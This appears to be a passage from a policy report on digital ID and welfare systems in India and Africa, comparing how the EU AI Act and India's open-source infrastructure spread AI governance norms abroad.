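Fingerprints accounted for only part of the improvement. In villages that had switched, wages came sooner even for people without a card, which suggests that payments sped up because banks were brought in and people were paid close to home. Leakage fell only among people who had cards. This comparison was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the rest, but it implies that a government could speed up its payments without collecting biometrics.

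### Ration cards in Jharkhand

The second study took place in Jharkhand, a poorer state in the east, where the government began requiring Aadhaar checks in 2016 at shops that sell subsidised grain. The researchers again used a lottery, among 132 blocks (administrative areas) in ten districts, and carried out more than 14,000 household surveys.

At first, customers only had to scan a finger at the counter. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar found in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (2022) that this changed neither the average value of the food households received nor the share that went missing, which was about 20 per cent. A fingerprint proves that the right customer came to the shop, but not that the dealer handed over the full amount of grain. Customers also made more wasted trips. The roughly 23 per cent of beneficiaries who had not linked an Aadhaar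 number to their ration card when the checks began lost about 10 per cent of their benefits.

In July 2017 the state began to use the machines' records to set how much grain it sent each shop. A shop that had recorded selling 70 of its 100 kilograms would get only 70 the next month. The value of the grain sent out fell by 31 per cent in the first month. About 70 per cent of that cut came out of leakage, but the rest was food that entitled households would otherwise have received. The probability that a household got no rice or wheat rose by ten percentage points. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) estimates that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

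The state calculated each dealer's leftover stock from eight to ten months of records and assumed that the grain was still in the shop, when much of it had probably been sold on the black market or had spoiled. Dealers passed the resulting shortage on to their customers. The state suspended the policy after complaints and later brought it back, calculating stock every month or two. The researchers estimate that starting every dealer's balance at zero would have reduced leakage by less but avoided the extra harm to customers.

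Jean Drèze, an economist who has long campaigned for the right to food in India, and his co-authors call the published summaries of these findings misleading in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, an article in Ideas for India. Their own survey of 890 households in Jharkhand had found that 7 per cent, mainly elderly couples and widows living alone, had no member with an Aadhaar number. They argue that the brief episode of 2017 doesn't change their verdict of "pain without gain". They are right about the fingerprint checks, which achieved nothing on their own. The later cuts did recover stolen grain, but the state could have recovered some of it without taking food from people entitled to it.

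Fingerprint problems are also only one reason poor Indians go without benefits. In a 2019 national survey cited by Muralidharan and colleagues, 1.5 per cent of people had been refused rations because of Aadhaar and 3.2 per cent for other reasons. For pensions the figures were 0.5 and 5.7 per cent. But homeless and third-gender people were more likely than others to lose a service because of Aadhaar, and even 2 per cent of India's population is more than 20 million people.

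### Why the results differed

Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the difference between Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand mainly to political priorities, although many people expected state capacity to explain it. Andhra Pradesh ranked third of 19 Indian states on a governance index and Jharkhand seventeenth, but Jharkhand introduced its system faster, with machines in more than 90 per cent of shops within six months. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service, so it never made the cards compulsory and let officials pay people whose fingerprints failed. Jharkhand, following the national government, wanted to save money. Its main backup was a code sent by text message, which people without a phone could not use.

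This explanation is persuasive but incomplete. The lotteries show what happened within each state, so they cannot show why one state did better than the other. One programme paid cash and the other supplied grain, which dealers can steal in other ways. Jharkhand's speed is also an odd measure of capacity, because installing machines quickly is easier than finding out who is going hungry and correcting the mistake. Andhra Pradesh had already piloted its cards for four years in other districts. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* notes that the state had more administrative capacity than many others and put considerable political effort into the project, and warns that other states may find it hard to do the same.

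The most useful lesson for other countries is to have a fallback that does not depend on the technology. In one district of Andhra Pradesh, a village official can approve a transaction if the machine fails. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend such offline options, along with constant checks on what beneficiaries receive.

World Bank (2023) describes registration for Fayda, Ethiopia's digital ID, as voluntary, but Biometric Update's *Mandatory digital ID for banking policy goes into effect in Ethiopia* reports that all bank customers have until 31 December 2026 to link their accounts to it. Less than half the population had registered by August, and the rural agents were late. People without documents can register if someone already registered vouches for them, which is a good safeguard, but it helps only if there is somewhere nearby to register. Enforcing the deadline strictly would repeat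 Jharkhand's mistake of making a system compulsory before everyone could use it.

### What the regulators can do

A data protection authority usually supervises these systems in the countries that adopt them. Many African countries have one, at least on paper. *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), by CIPIT, a research centre at a Kenyan university, counts 44 countries with data protection laws and 37 with working authorities.

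Ethiopia is still setting up enforcement of its data protection law. The law took effect on 24 July 2024 and made the existing communications regulator responsible for enforcing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority governance in Personal Data Protection Proclamation*. In November 2025 the regulator was still building up its staff, and four of the directives it needed were awaiting approval, according to Addis Fortune's *ECA Launches Digital Portal to Enforce Data Protection*. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, co-hosted the workshop where the regulator previewed its new enforcement portal. In March 2026 the World Bank was still helping to get the data protection body running.

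Shega's *One Year On, Ethiopia's Personal Data Protection Law Faces a Slow Path* reports that the law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for violations involving children or sensitive data. But fines of that size do little until a regulator has the staff to investigate violations.

Other MOSIP countries have gone further. Uganda won its first criminal conviction under its data law in July 2025 and jailed a director of an online lender for using personal data without consent, according to WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026). Nigeria's data protection commission fined the television company MultiChoice $500,000. Nigeria also fined Meta $220 million, according to Raji's *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa* (2026), although its competition and consumer protection agency imposed that penalty.

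All three targets were private companies. A small authority will find it much harder to investigate the identity agency or welfare ministry of the government that pays its salaries. When Kenya's government pressed ahead with its identity card without a data protection assessment, it was a judge who stopped it.

African data protection authorities often lack the budget to hire staff and carry out full investigations, and few of their staff know much about AI, according to *DPAs and AI regulation in Africa* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Someone has sued Nigeria's government for failing to fund its authority, and the authority in Mauritius has complained of cuts. South Africa, which joined MOSIP's partners in 2025, has one of the best-funded regulators on the continent, but the regulator reports that it cannot keep skilled staff, according to Cenfri's *Reassessing the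 role of data protection authorities in Africa*. Lesotho passed its data protection law in 2011 and went more than a decade without appointing its data protection commission.

Juma and Faturoti, in *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, also find that enforcement is inconsistent, which they attribute to fragmented rules and low public awareness as well as limited capacity. Cenfri suggests giving more of the work to regulators that already supervise particular industries, such as central banks. This makes sense for payments, where the central bank has inspectors. It would help less with welfare, which usually has no outside regulator.

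### Can they supervise AI?

African governments are writing AI rules quickly, but it is much less certain that anyone can enforce them. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa* (2026) describes a steep rise in AI policies, guidelines and bills since the start of the year, and WeeTracker counts sixteen national AI strategies.

National readiness scores do not, on their own, show whether a government can run and supervise these systems. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) criticises a method of rating countries' cybersecurity that assessors have applied in more than 85 countries, often with World Bank involvement. The ratings come mainly from workshops with officials, regulators, companies and campaign groups. A country can earn a good mark for running a public awareness campaign even if it reached few people. Newer AI indices follow the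 same approach and don't agree very well, with an average correlation of only between 33 and 47 per cent among seven leading ones.

Albayaydh and Flechais base their case largely on earlier fieldwork about smart devices in Jordanian homes, where a domestic worker may not know that a camera is filming her or whom she could complain to. A welfare office is a very different setting, but claimants there face a similar problem. A claimant has to know that a computer flagged her, understand why, and find someone with the power to reverse the flag.

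The Jharkhand study shows why an inspector would need to look beyond the government's own data. Official records showed the state sending out 31 per cent less grain, which looked like a success against corruption. The researchers learned that households had lost food only by asking them what they had received. In Andhra Pradesh, spending stayed flat, so the records alone would have wrongly suggested that the smartcards had achieved nothing. Politicians there nearly cancelled the project because local officials, who were losing illicit income, kept reporting faults. In Jharkhand, many officials had dismissed campaigners' accurate reports of hardship as exaggeration.

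A machine-learning model that flags suspicious claims would be harder to check than Jharkhand's system, which simply subtracted each shop's recorded leftover grain from its next delivery. A regulator auditing the model properly would have to survey the people it rejected, find out how many were entitled to help and compare error rates across groups. This work requires statisticians and survey teams more than AI experts. Testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities would require different specialists and the developer's cooperation, so a country could become good at auditing welfare systems without becoming any more able to test frontier models.

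### Does the infrastructure build capacity or need it?

Muralidharan and colleagues present the Andhra Pradesh smartcards as an investment in state capacity. Economists have argued that politicians neglect such investments because the benefits arrive after they leave office. The smartcards paid for themselves many times over within two years, so a politician could see the benefits while still in office.

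Ethiopia's experience gives this view some support. In 2017, 36 per cent of its adults, and 46 per cent of women, had no local identity card. Local offices filled in these paper cards by hand, and people who moved home often had trouble getting one. The new system lets the state identify such people anywhere in the country. Officials already use it to find duplicate taxpayer numbers and to link farmers' records to those of their land, which few governments could do with paper ledgers.

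The World Bank, which has the most experience of financing these systems, lists low institutional capacity and outdated laws among the obstacles to them. Zemichael similarly recommends MOSIP only to countries prepared to invest in skilled people. On this view, a government needs a fairly competent administration before it starts, or the system will fail or harm the people it was meant to help.

Both views are partly right, because they concern different abilities. A shared identity system can quickly help a government recognise people and pay them. It does much less to help the government manage contracts or find and correct mistakes, and it makes mistakes more harmful, because one wrong setting can affect every ration shop in a state. Ethiopia's budget follows the same pattern, with about seventy times as much money for registering people as for setting up a data protection commission. A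 government in that position could add an automated eligibility check well before anyone outside the ministry could question the results.

A ministry with few engineers will tend to leave MOSIP's default settings unchanged, whereas Uganda and Ethiopia had the staff to change those that did not suit them. The software's makers may therefore have the most influence over privacy settings in states with the weakest administrations. But rules that officials must carry out, such as a right to human review of automated decisions, are least likely to work in those states.

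## How does the European Union spread its AI rules, and does India's route work differently?

Foreign companies follow the European Union's rules to sell to its 450 million consumers, and foreign governments sometimes copy those rules. India offers governments software they want, with few conditions. The EU's route suits rules for AI developers better because it reaches the companies that build the models, although there is little evidence so far that its AI Act has changed what companies do outside Europe. India's route reaches government ministries, over which the EU's market gives it little influence.

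### Bradford's conditions and the GDPR

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect". In her theory, a company that wants European customers must make a product that complies with EU rules. It can then sell that product everywhere, or make a second, less regulated version for other countries. If the second version would cost more than it saves, the company ends up following EU rules worldwide, though no treaty obliges it to.

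*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) sets out Bradford's five conditions for EU rules to spread abroad. The EU market has to be large enough that companies won't give it up. The EU needs the expertise and authority to write and enforce rules. Its rules have to be stricter than other countries', so that a product made for Europe is legal elsewhere too. Demand has to be inelastic, meaning that regulation doesn't drive customers or sellers away. Finally, it has to be hard to make separate European and non-European versions of the product.

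The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, met these conditions unusually well. It covers companies anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU, and regulators can fine them up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. Once companies had been forced to rebuild how they collected consent and stored data, they had little reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, adds that data flows are hard to divide by country, and names Apple and Google among the companies that adopted the GDPR's standards for their global business.

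Companies can apply EU rules to some users and not others. In 2018 Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America had a contract with its American parent company instead of its Irish subsidiary, which took them out of the GDPR's reach.

Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four meanings of "Brussels effect", a term people use loosely. The EU may write a law that directly binds companies abroad. Companies may apply EU rules in places where no law requires it, which is the case Bradford's theory mainly explains. Other legislatures may copy the EU's text, as Brazil and California did to differing degrees with the GDPR. And the EU may get its rules into treaties and technical standards.

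Governments copied the GDPR partly to make it easier for their companies to receive Europeans' personal data. The European Commission can declare a country's data protection "adequate", which lets companies there receive the data without extra safeguards. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* cites research linking these decisions to increases of up to 14 per cent in digital trade. ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes much of the EU's digital regulation, calls the arrangement "regulatory imperialism". It counted sixteen decisions in force, only two of them for developing countries (Argentina and Uruguay). Kenya had passed a data protection law with the EU's support but was still waiting for a decision.

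ITIF has a point about the unequal bargain, but Kenyans did gain from the law. In 2021 a judge used it to halt the government's identity cards.

The AI Act offers governments no comparable reward for copying it. A country that does so gains no easier access to European data or customers, because each company must still show that its own product complies. This is probably the largest difference between the two laws as models for other parliaments.

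### The 2022 forecast

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sorted AI systems by use, banning a few and requiring checks on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the proposal would spread as the GDPR had. They tentatively concluded that parts of it were likely to produce both forms of the Brussels effect, and that EU rules would spread further than American or Chinese ones.

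They reasoned mostly from the cost of keeping two versions of a product. If EU rules require a basic change early in development, a developer that keeps a different version for other markets would have to maintain two sets of technology from then on. They therefore expected companies to sell EU-compliant medical devices, some worker-management systems, some legal software and some biometric systems outside Europe. High-risk systems made up an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market.

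Siegmann and Anderljung thought market forces were less likely to spread EU rules to credit scoring and various government applications, because those markets tend to be regional. A system that decides who gets welfare in Morocco is built around Moroccan programmes and records, so its supplier saves little by giving it European features. The systems that governments add to digital public infrastructure are therefore among those that Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU rules to influence least through the market.

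Others were more doubtful at the time. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* summarised a report that predicted the Act would have global impact but a limited Brussels effect.

Both forecasts predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Siegmann and Anderljung had noted that legislators might add rules for general-purpose models, and the final Act of 2024 contains a chapter on them. Their main forecast, about high-risk products, can't be tested yet because the duties on those products have not begun.

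### The 2026 postponement

Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. National Law Review reports that the amendment delayed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. High-risk AI embedded in products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association.

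| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with a chatbot; the EU can enforce the duties on model developers |
| December 2026 | Bans on systems that make intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
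| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, says the Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Some accounts still give the old date. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* calls the Act "fully applicable from August 2026", and Okoro and Radeljić's *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) lists high-risk requirements among those that took effect that month. A Nigerian company that scores borrowers for a European bank could read either and conclude that it was already breaking rules that don't start until December 2027.

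Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment is mostly cosmetic and only gives the EU more time. That is fair for the high-risk rules, but the amendment also added the two bans in the table, which the Slovenian regulator AKOS describes, and enlarged the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

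The delay mainly weakens the Act's influence on norms for using AI. Companies now have less reason to redesign hiring or credit systems, and governments drafting their own laws can see that the EU hesitated over the same provisions. The duties on developers of the most capable models, which are the Act's AI safety norms, stayed on schedule.

### What citing the Act proves

The best-known evidence that the Act is spreading is a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, published in July 2026. Its main finding, as Hajdari reports, is that 47 per cent of the companies citing the Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. The Foundation called this a Brussels effect that is "not yet broad-based" but visible.

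The Act's reach outside the EU is smaller than the percentages suggest. Only 13 per cent of the companies in the sample, roughly 390, had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 per cent of those, about 205, cited the Act. Of the companies that cited it, 47 per cent were outside the EU, which is fewer than 100 companies, or around 3 per cent of the sample. American companies made up 35 per cent of that group, about 34, and more than half of those were in information technology. These few companies may well be the ones that matter most for AI.

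Hajdari also writes that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but a company can be bound by it even if its headquarters are elsewhere. The Act applies to an American company that sells an AI system in the EU, and to a provider outside the EU whose system's output is used there. These companies are legally required to comply, so they belong in Greenleaf's category of laws that reach abroad. A company that also followed the rules for its customers in Texas or Kenya, where the Act doesn't require it, would be evidence for Bradford's theory.

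Okoro and Radeljić, who studied South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, describe other pressures that could lead a company to mention the Act. A European customer may write AI clauses into a contract, including rights to audit the supplier. A company may need evidence of good AI governance to win European business. Banks may worry about what their supervisors or investors will think. Through contracts, EU rules can reach an African software firm without any African government passing a law. However, the firm owes its duties to the customer, and the people whose data it processes gain no rights they could enforce.

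The Foundation's data comes from public disclosures and companies' survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. Nobody inspected the companies' systems. Companies that cited the Act did better on measures a board can announce, such as an AI strategy, and non-EU companies that cited it did better than those in the EU. But large companies with compliance departments are more likely both to cite a foreign law and to publish a strategy, so the Act may not have caused these differences.

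Company practice looks weaker. Only 12.4 per cent of companies worldwide had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. Thomson Reuters reported that 72 per cent of companies in an earlier study of the same dataset carried out no AI impact assessments. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* argues that the Act is becoming a global benchmark, but concedes that "influence is not the same as impact" and that some American firms have responded to earlier EU laws with Europe-only versions of their products.

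### South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil

Governments have borrowed the Act's vocabulary more readily than its enforcement. South Korea passed its law in December 2024, months after the EU's, and it took effect in January 2026. It singles out "high-impact" AI, much as the EU singles out high-risk AI. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the Korean law requires no outside audit before a product goes on sale. The law also has no list of banned uses like the EU's. Its fines stop at 30 million won (about €21,000), while the worst breaches of the EU Act can cost a company 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

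The Korean law also has safety duties for very large models, which few other countries have, but they start at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's figure. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules but not Korea's safety duties. Schwab and colleagues suggest that such differences may make it hard for a developer operating in both places to combine the two regimes.

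Vietnam's law is closer to the European text. The National Assembly passed it in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check against set requirements, before anyone uses them, and foreign suppliers need a contact in the country. Conformity assessment is characteristic of EU regulation and comes from the EU's safety rules for products such as toys and machinery. Vietnamese product law already used such checks, so they don't prove copying, but together with the risk levels and the timing they make European influence likely. The bans are more distinctly Vietnamese and cover faked content that seriously threatens national security or public order.

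Brazil's bill draws the most clearly of the three on the EU's rules. The Senate approved it in December 2024, but the lower house had not passed it by the end of July 2026. It sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk. Almada describes it as an attempt to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights in the EU's approach. CEPA reports that industry has already succeeded in getting some of the high-risk provisions weakened.

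The Brazilian bill shows a weakness in the EU's position. The EU has only limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights, so it wrote the AI Act largely as a product safety law. Brazil's Congress has no such limit and can give people rights against AI systems. Almada argues that the EU's rules are therefore not necessarily the strictest. If another country's rules are stricter, a company that complies with the EU's may still break the law there, and one of Bradford's conditions fails.

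CEPA argues more broadly that few countries have copied the EU AI Act. The United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland have all chosen lighter rules. CEPA says this is because the text is hard to follow even for EU lawyers, it came before international bodies had agreed on much, and it makes companies pay for checks before they have sold anything. Almada adds that many countries lack the experts to apply such a law, and that governments keen on digital sovereignty may deliberately avoid a European template.

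Some of this is out of date. CEPA named Canada and Brazil as the EU's closest followers among larger economies, but Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, and Vietnam has since passed its AI law. The overall judgement still holds. Schwab and colleagues found that governments outside the EU have widely adopted the idea of regulating general-purpose models, usually without placing binding rules on the developers.

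Crum thinks the Brussels effect is the wrong model for AI. Regulators don't yet know which rules work, so he expects them to try different ones, watch each other and copy what succeeds, with the EU learning from other countries as much as they learn from it. The EU's postponement of its rules for risky AI systems gives this idea some support. Korea and Vietnam are putting their own such rules into effect first, so for a time European officials will have more to learn about enforcement from them than they will from the EU.

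### One model, several sets of paperwork

The EU's influence over the most capable models depends largely on whether developers can treat Europe differently from everywhere else. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) lists the code's main demands: a written safety and security framework, evaluations before release, a report on each model, and incident reports with deadlines that depend on severity.

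Signing the EU's AI code of practice is voluntary. Companies that decline must still obey the AI Act, but can show their compliance in another way (Chatham House, *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics*, 2025). By August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed and Google had said it would, but Meta had not signed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code's safety chapter might shape what people around the world expect of developers.

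Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about whether the EU's AI rules will spread beyond Europe. One side argues that companies can vary their compliance by market more easily with AI than they could with data protection. Training the model is the expensive part, and it is finished before any regulator sees the result. The developer can then sell the same model everywhere, giving European customers a full set of risk assessments and others a few pages. On this view, the EU's rules would affect the product worldwide only if they required changes to the model itself and specified them early enough.

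The opposing argument is that the code does apply to the model itself, since its safety measures concern what a developer does to the model and not to each application. Making a separate model for each market would cost too much, so a developer that signs will in effect follow the code everywhere.

Both arguments are right about some of the duties. Suppose an American developer plans to release one model in Germany and in Kenya:

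- **Evaluations.** A test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons gives the same answer in both countries. Once the developer has paid for it on Germany's account, repeating or skipping it for Kenya saves nothing.
- **Training the model to refuse dangerous requests.** Keeping a second, less careful version for Kenya would mean more training, testing and maintenance, with little to gain.
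- **Filters.** Many developers also screen requests and answers with separate software. They can switch this on or off by country fairly cheaply.
- **Documents and incident reports.** These go to the AI Office. Nothing in EU law obliges the developer to send them to Nairobi.

Kenyans would probably benefit from the tests and the training, but their government would not get the evidence. It therefore could not tell whether the developer had done the work properly or whether the filters protecting Germans also protected Kenyans.

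A developer can also release a model elsewhere first and in Europe once the EU paperwork is ready. Euronews (2026) reports on a Centre for the Governance of AI study of 375 language models released between 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld at least 11 per cent of releases in the EU compared with the United States. The most commonly cited reasons were the EU's competition rules for large platforms, its data protection law and the AI Act. Companies also delayed or withheld 7 per cent in the United Kingdom, where the AI Act doesn't apply, so the Act can explain only part of the European figure. The study shows that big companies are willing to treat Europe separately, though in most cases they didn't.

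Even when a developer follows the same practices worldwide, the EU may not be the reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the EU's code existed, and it partly formalized what they were already doing. California now also requires large developers to publish such frameworks. The code may mainly make it harder for companies to drop these practices later.

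The EU's influence depends on enforcement. The AI Office can demand information, run its own evaluations and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU. Of the eleven jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample that have a body for evaluating AI, only the EU has one with the power to act on what it finds. But the Office's powers over model developers became usable only in August 2026, and critics say it is under-resourced. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* reports that the EU has hardly begun to appoint the bodies that will assess AI systems, and predicts that evaluators will fall back on methods from the countries that build those systems, mainly the United States. The EU therefore shares some of Ethiopia's and Kenya's difficulty in supervising technology that others build, though it has much more money and a market that companies don't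 want to lose.

Christoph suggests that the EU's AI Office could help other countries use its work by requiring every evaluation summary to state the model version, how much access the testers had, which methods they used and which dangers they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo could read the summary and decide whether to accept it without ordering another test. He thinks this would appeal most to countries that import AI. It would particularly suit a data protection authority with only a few staff, if the Office or the developer agreed to share the reports.

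### The two routes compared

| | The EU's route | India's route |
|---|---|---|
| What travels | Legal duties and, sometimes, legal text | Software, default settings, technical help and training |
| Whom it binds | Companies that sell AI in the EU or whose output people use there; where a government copies the law, those it names | Nobody under Indian law; officials in the adopting country work within the software's design |
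| Why anyone complies | To keep European customers and avoid fines | The software is cheap, works at scale and reduces dependence on a vendor |
| Who can enforce | The AI Office and national regulators, within the EU | The adopting country's own regulators and courts; for licensed payment technology, the contract adds some Indian leverage |
| What leaving costs | The EU market, for a company; little, for a government that copied the AI Act | Moving the records, retraining staff and reconnecting banks and ministries |
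| Which AI norms fit | Testing models, documenting risks, reporting incidents, checking high-risk products | Fallbacks when a face or fingerprint match fails, consent, logs, tests of biometric devices |

A country that has registered 50 million people on one system is unlikely to replace it without good reason, whereas a parliament can quickly repeal a law it copied from the EU. But the difficulty of replacing MOSIP gives its makers little power, because a country can keep the software and ignore their advice, as Uganda did. The EU can keep making a company's access to customers depend on its conduct. To do something similar, India would have to attach conditions to its help, for instance by licensing an AI component only to governments that guarantee the right to appeal to a human, and adopters might then look elsewhere.

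India's route can reach foreign ministries through the software they install. EU rules have little influence on them, because ministries don't sell anything in Europe. No European regulator can order Morocco to let a claimant challenge the household score that made her lose a benefit. But the software that handles her claim could at least include a button, on by default, that sends her case to an official. The ministry would still decide whether an official reads it.

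The advantage disappears for frontier models. Neither MOSIP nor the technology behind UPI runs on one, and their developers have no say in how anyone trains them. A government could require a company to show safety test results before connecting its chatbot to the national identity system, but that power would belong to the government, regardless of who wrote the identity software.

### Indian software under European-style law

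Both routes already affect most of the countries that use MOSIP, because their data protection laws draw heavily on European law. For example, a bank in Ethiopia might confirm a loan applicant's identity through Fayda, the national ID system built on MOSIP. MOSIP's design affects which details about her the bank receives. If a computer then refuses her the loan without human involvement, she can turn to Ethiopia's European-style data protection law. The EU's AI Act does not apply, because the case has no connection to Europe.

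In an example from Okoro and Radeljić, an African company produces a credit score that a European lender relies on. The Act may cover the company even though its computers and staff are in Nairobi or Lagos. Two applicants scored by the same software in the same office could then have different protections, depending on where the lender is.

An Ethiopian bank might also buy its scoring model from a European supplier. From December 2027 that supplier will have to document the system's intended purpose, accuracy and limits for its European customers, and the bank could ask for the same documentation. Okoro and Radeljić warn that suppliers may refuse, citing trade secrecy or security, and that the bank may use the model in ways the documentation doesn't cover. The bank would do well to settle both issues in the contract.

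Software and law can also compensate for each other's weaknesses. European-style laws require public bodies to collect no more data than they need, but compliance is hard to check from outside. MOSIP's separate tokens for each ministry make such laws easier to obey, and the law can forbid officials from switching the tokens off.

Kamath and Teevan, in *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'*, argue that the EU should deliberately combine the routes by taking up India's techno-legal approach, as it plans to with its digital identity wallet, and working with India, Brazil and Japan on shared open protocols. MOSIP's wallet and the EU's already draw on some of the same protocols, which makes this more realistic. A shared protocol can let someone prove that she is over 65 without revealing her date of birth. But the countries would still have to agree on whether a pension office may ask for it, and on what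 happens to her pension if she refuses.

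## What rules for AI does India attach to its digital infrastructure?

India has attached few binding AI rules to its digital infrastructure so far. The government's AI guidelines of November 2025 are mostly voluntary and rely on existing laws, and the declaration from the AI summit it hosted in February 2026 is not binding. The firmest rules are the spending limits that NPCI, which runs the UPI payment system, has set for software that pays on a person's behalf. NPCI planned to launch a fuller protocol for AI agents in September 2026 but postponed it. No foreign government appears to have adopted any of these rules.

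### Writing consent into software

The Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) summed up the techno-legal approach as "digital architecture enforces what law requires". Its main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), the consent design behind the Account Aggregator system for bank records.

When a shopkeeper approves a lender's request for her bank records, the aggregator turns the request into a digitally signed file called a consent token. The token lists the records, the purpose and the period, how often the lender may fetch the records, how long it may keep them and when the permission ends. Her bank checks the signature and the dates before sending anything. She can withdraw her consent later, and the bank should then refuse further requests.

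The software enforces much of this. The bank sends records only if the token is valid, the records fall within the agreed dates, and the permission has not expired. The system also logs each step, which helps if the shopkeeper later complains.

Once the lender has opened the records, though, they sit on its own computers, where the aggregator cannot see them. The token may let the lender keep them for a month, but the software cannot detect whether the lender deleted them or used them to train a credit model. The purpose is only a label that the lender picked, and the shopkeeper may have tapped "approve" because she needed the money and no lender would consider her otherwise. Finding out about any of this requires an inspector, who for most lenders comes from the Reserve Bank.

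### From bank records to training data

The drafting committee considered extending the design to the data that developers use to train AI models. Under "DEPA for AI Training", a hospital with chest scans would sign an electronic contract with a developer, whose program would then train on the scans inside a sealed computing environment. The developer would receive the trained model but not the scans. Random noise added during training would limit how much the model could reveal about any one patient.

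The committee acknowledged that privacy techniques of this kind can make a model perform worse, and that the design does little to govern what happens after training. For example, a hospital could consent to every use of its scans and still end up with a model that misses tuberculosis in women. The committee therefore wanted algorithmic audits and rules for sensitive sectors alongside DEPA.

In January 2026 the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, went further in a white paper that applies the approach to the whole life of an AI system, according to IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*. The law firm AMLEGALS, in *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance”*, lists its foundations as standardised automated checks, audit trails, low-cost compliance through public infrastructure, and readiness for future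 change. Vision IAS's *White Paper on ‘Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework’* (2026) lists difficulties from the white paper, including keeping systems accurate while they comply and fitting the approach to other countries' rules. It also mentions the difference between an AI system's users and its subjects, which matters for welfare because the official who uses a fraud detector may have agreed to its terms, while the claimant it scores has not.

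The approach works best for rules that a machine can test, such as "Pay no more than 5,000 rupees." A machine cannot test "Treat claimants fairly" until somebody decides which error rates to compare and how large a gap to tolerate, and making those decisions involves most of the argument about fairness.

### The AI Governance Guidelines

The IT ministry appointed the drafting committee in July 2025, after more than 2,500 people and organisations had commented on an earlier draft. The computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran chaired it. Its members included Rahul Matthan, a lawyer who argues that India governs its infrastructure through software defaults, and Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of iSPIRT, a volunteer group that helped design India Stack. Given these members, it is not surprising that the committee's final text refers to digital public infrastructure throughout.

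The committee adapted seven principles, which it calls sutras, from a set that a Reserve Bank committee had written for the financial sector. The principles are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Under innovation over restraint, regulators should favour responsible innovation over caution, other things being equal. Most governments would readily accept the other six.

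India's general policy is to regulate uses of AI, through each sector's regulator, rather than the underlying technology. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law "at this stage". Existing law already covers many of the harms that worried it. For example, using a deepfake to impersonate someone can be an offence under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. But the committee also found gaps. India bans the use of prenatal scans to learn the sex of a foetus, because some families abort girls, and the committee wanted that law reviewed in case AI models that read scans could reveal the sex.

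Beyond existing law, the committee relied on voluntary codes. Companies that adopt them would receive certificates, technical help and access to supervised trials. Regulators may later make some of the measures compulsory. The committee also proposed a graded liability system, in which a company's responsibility depends on its role, the risk and how careful it was. It noted the Reserve Bank committee's advice to be tolerant of a financial firm's first mistake.

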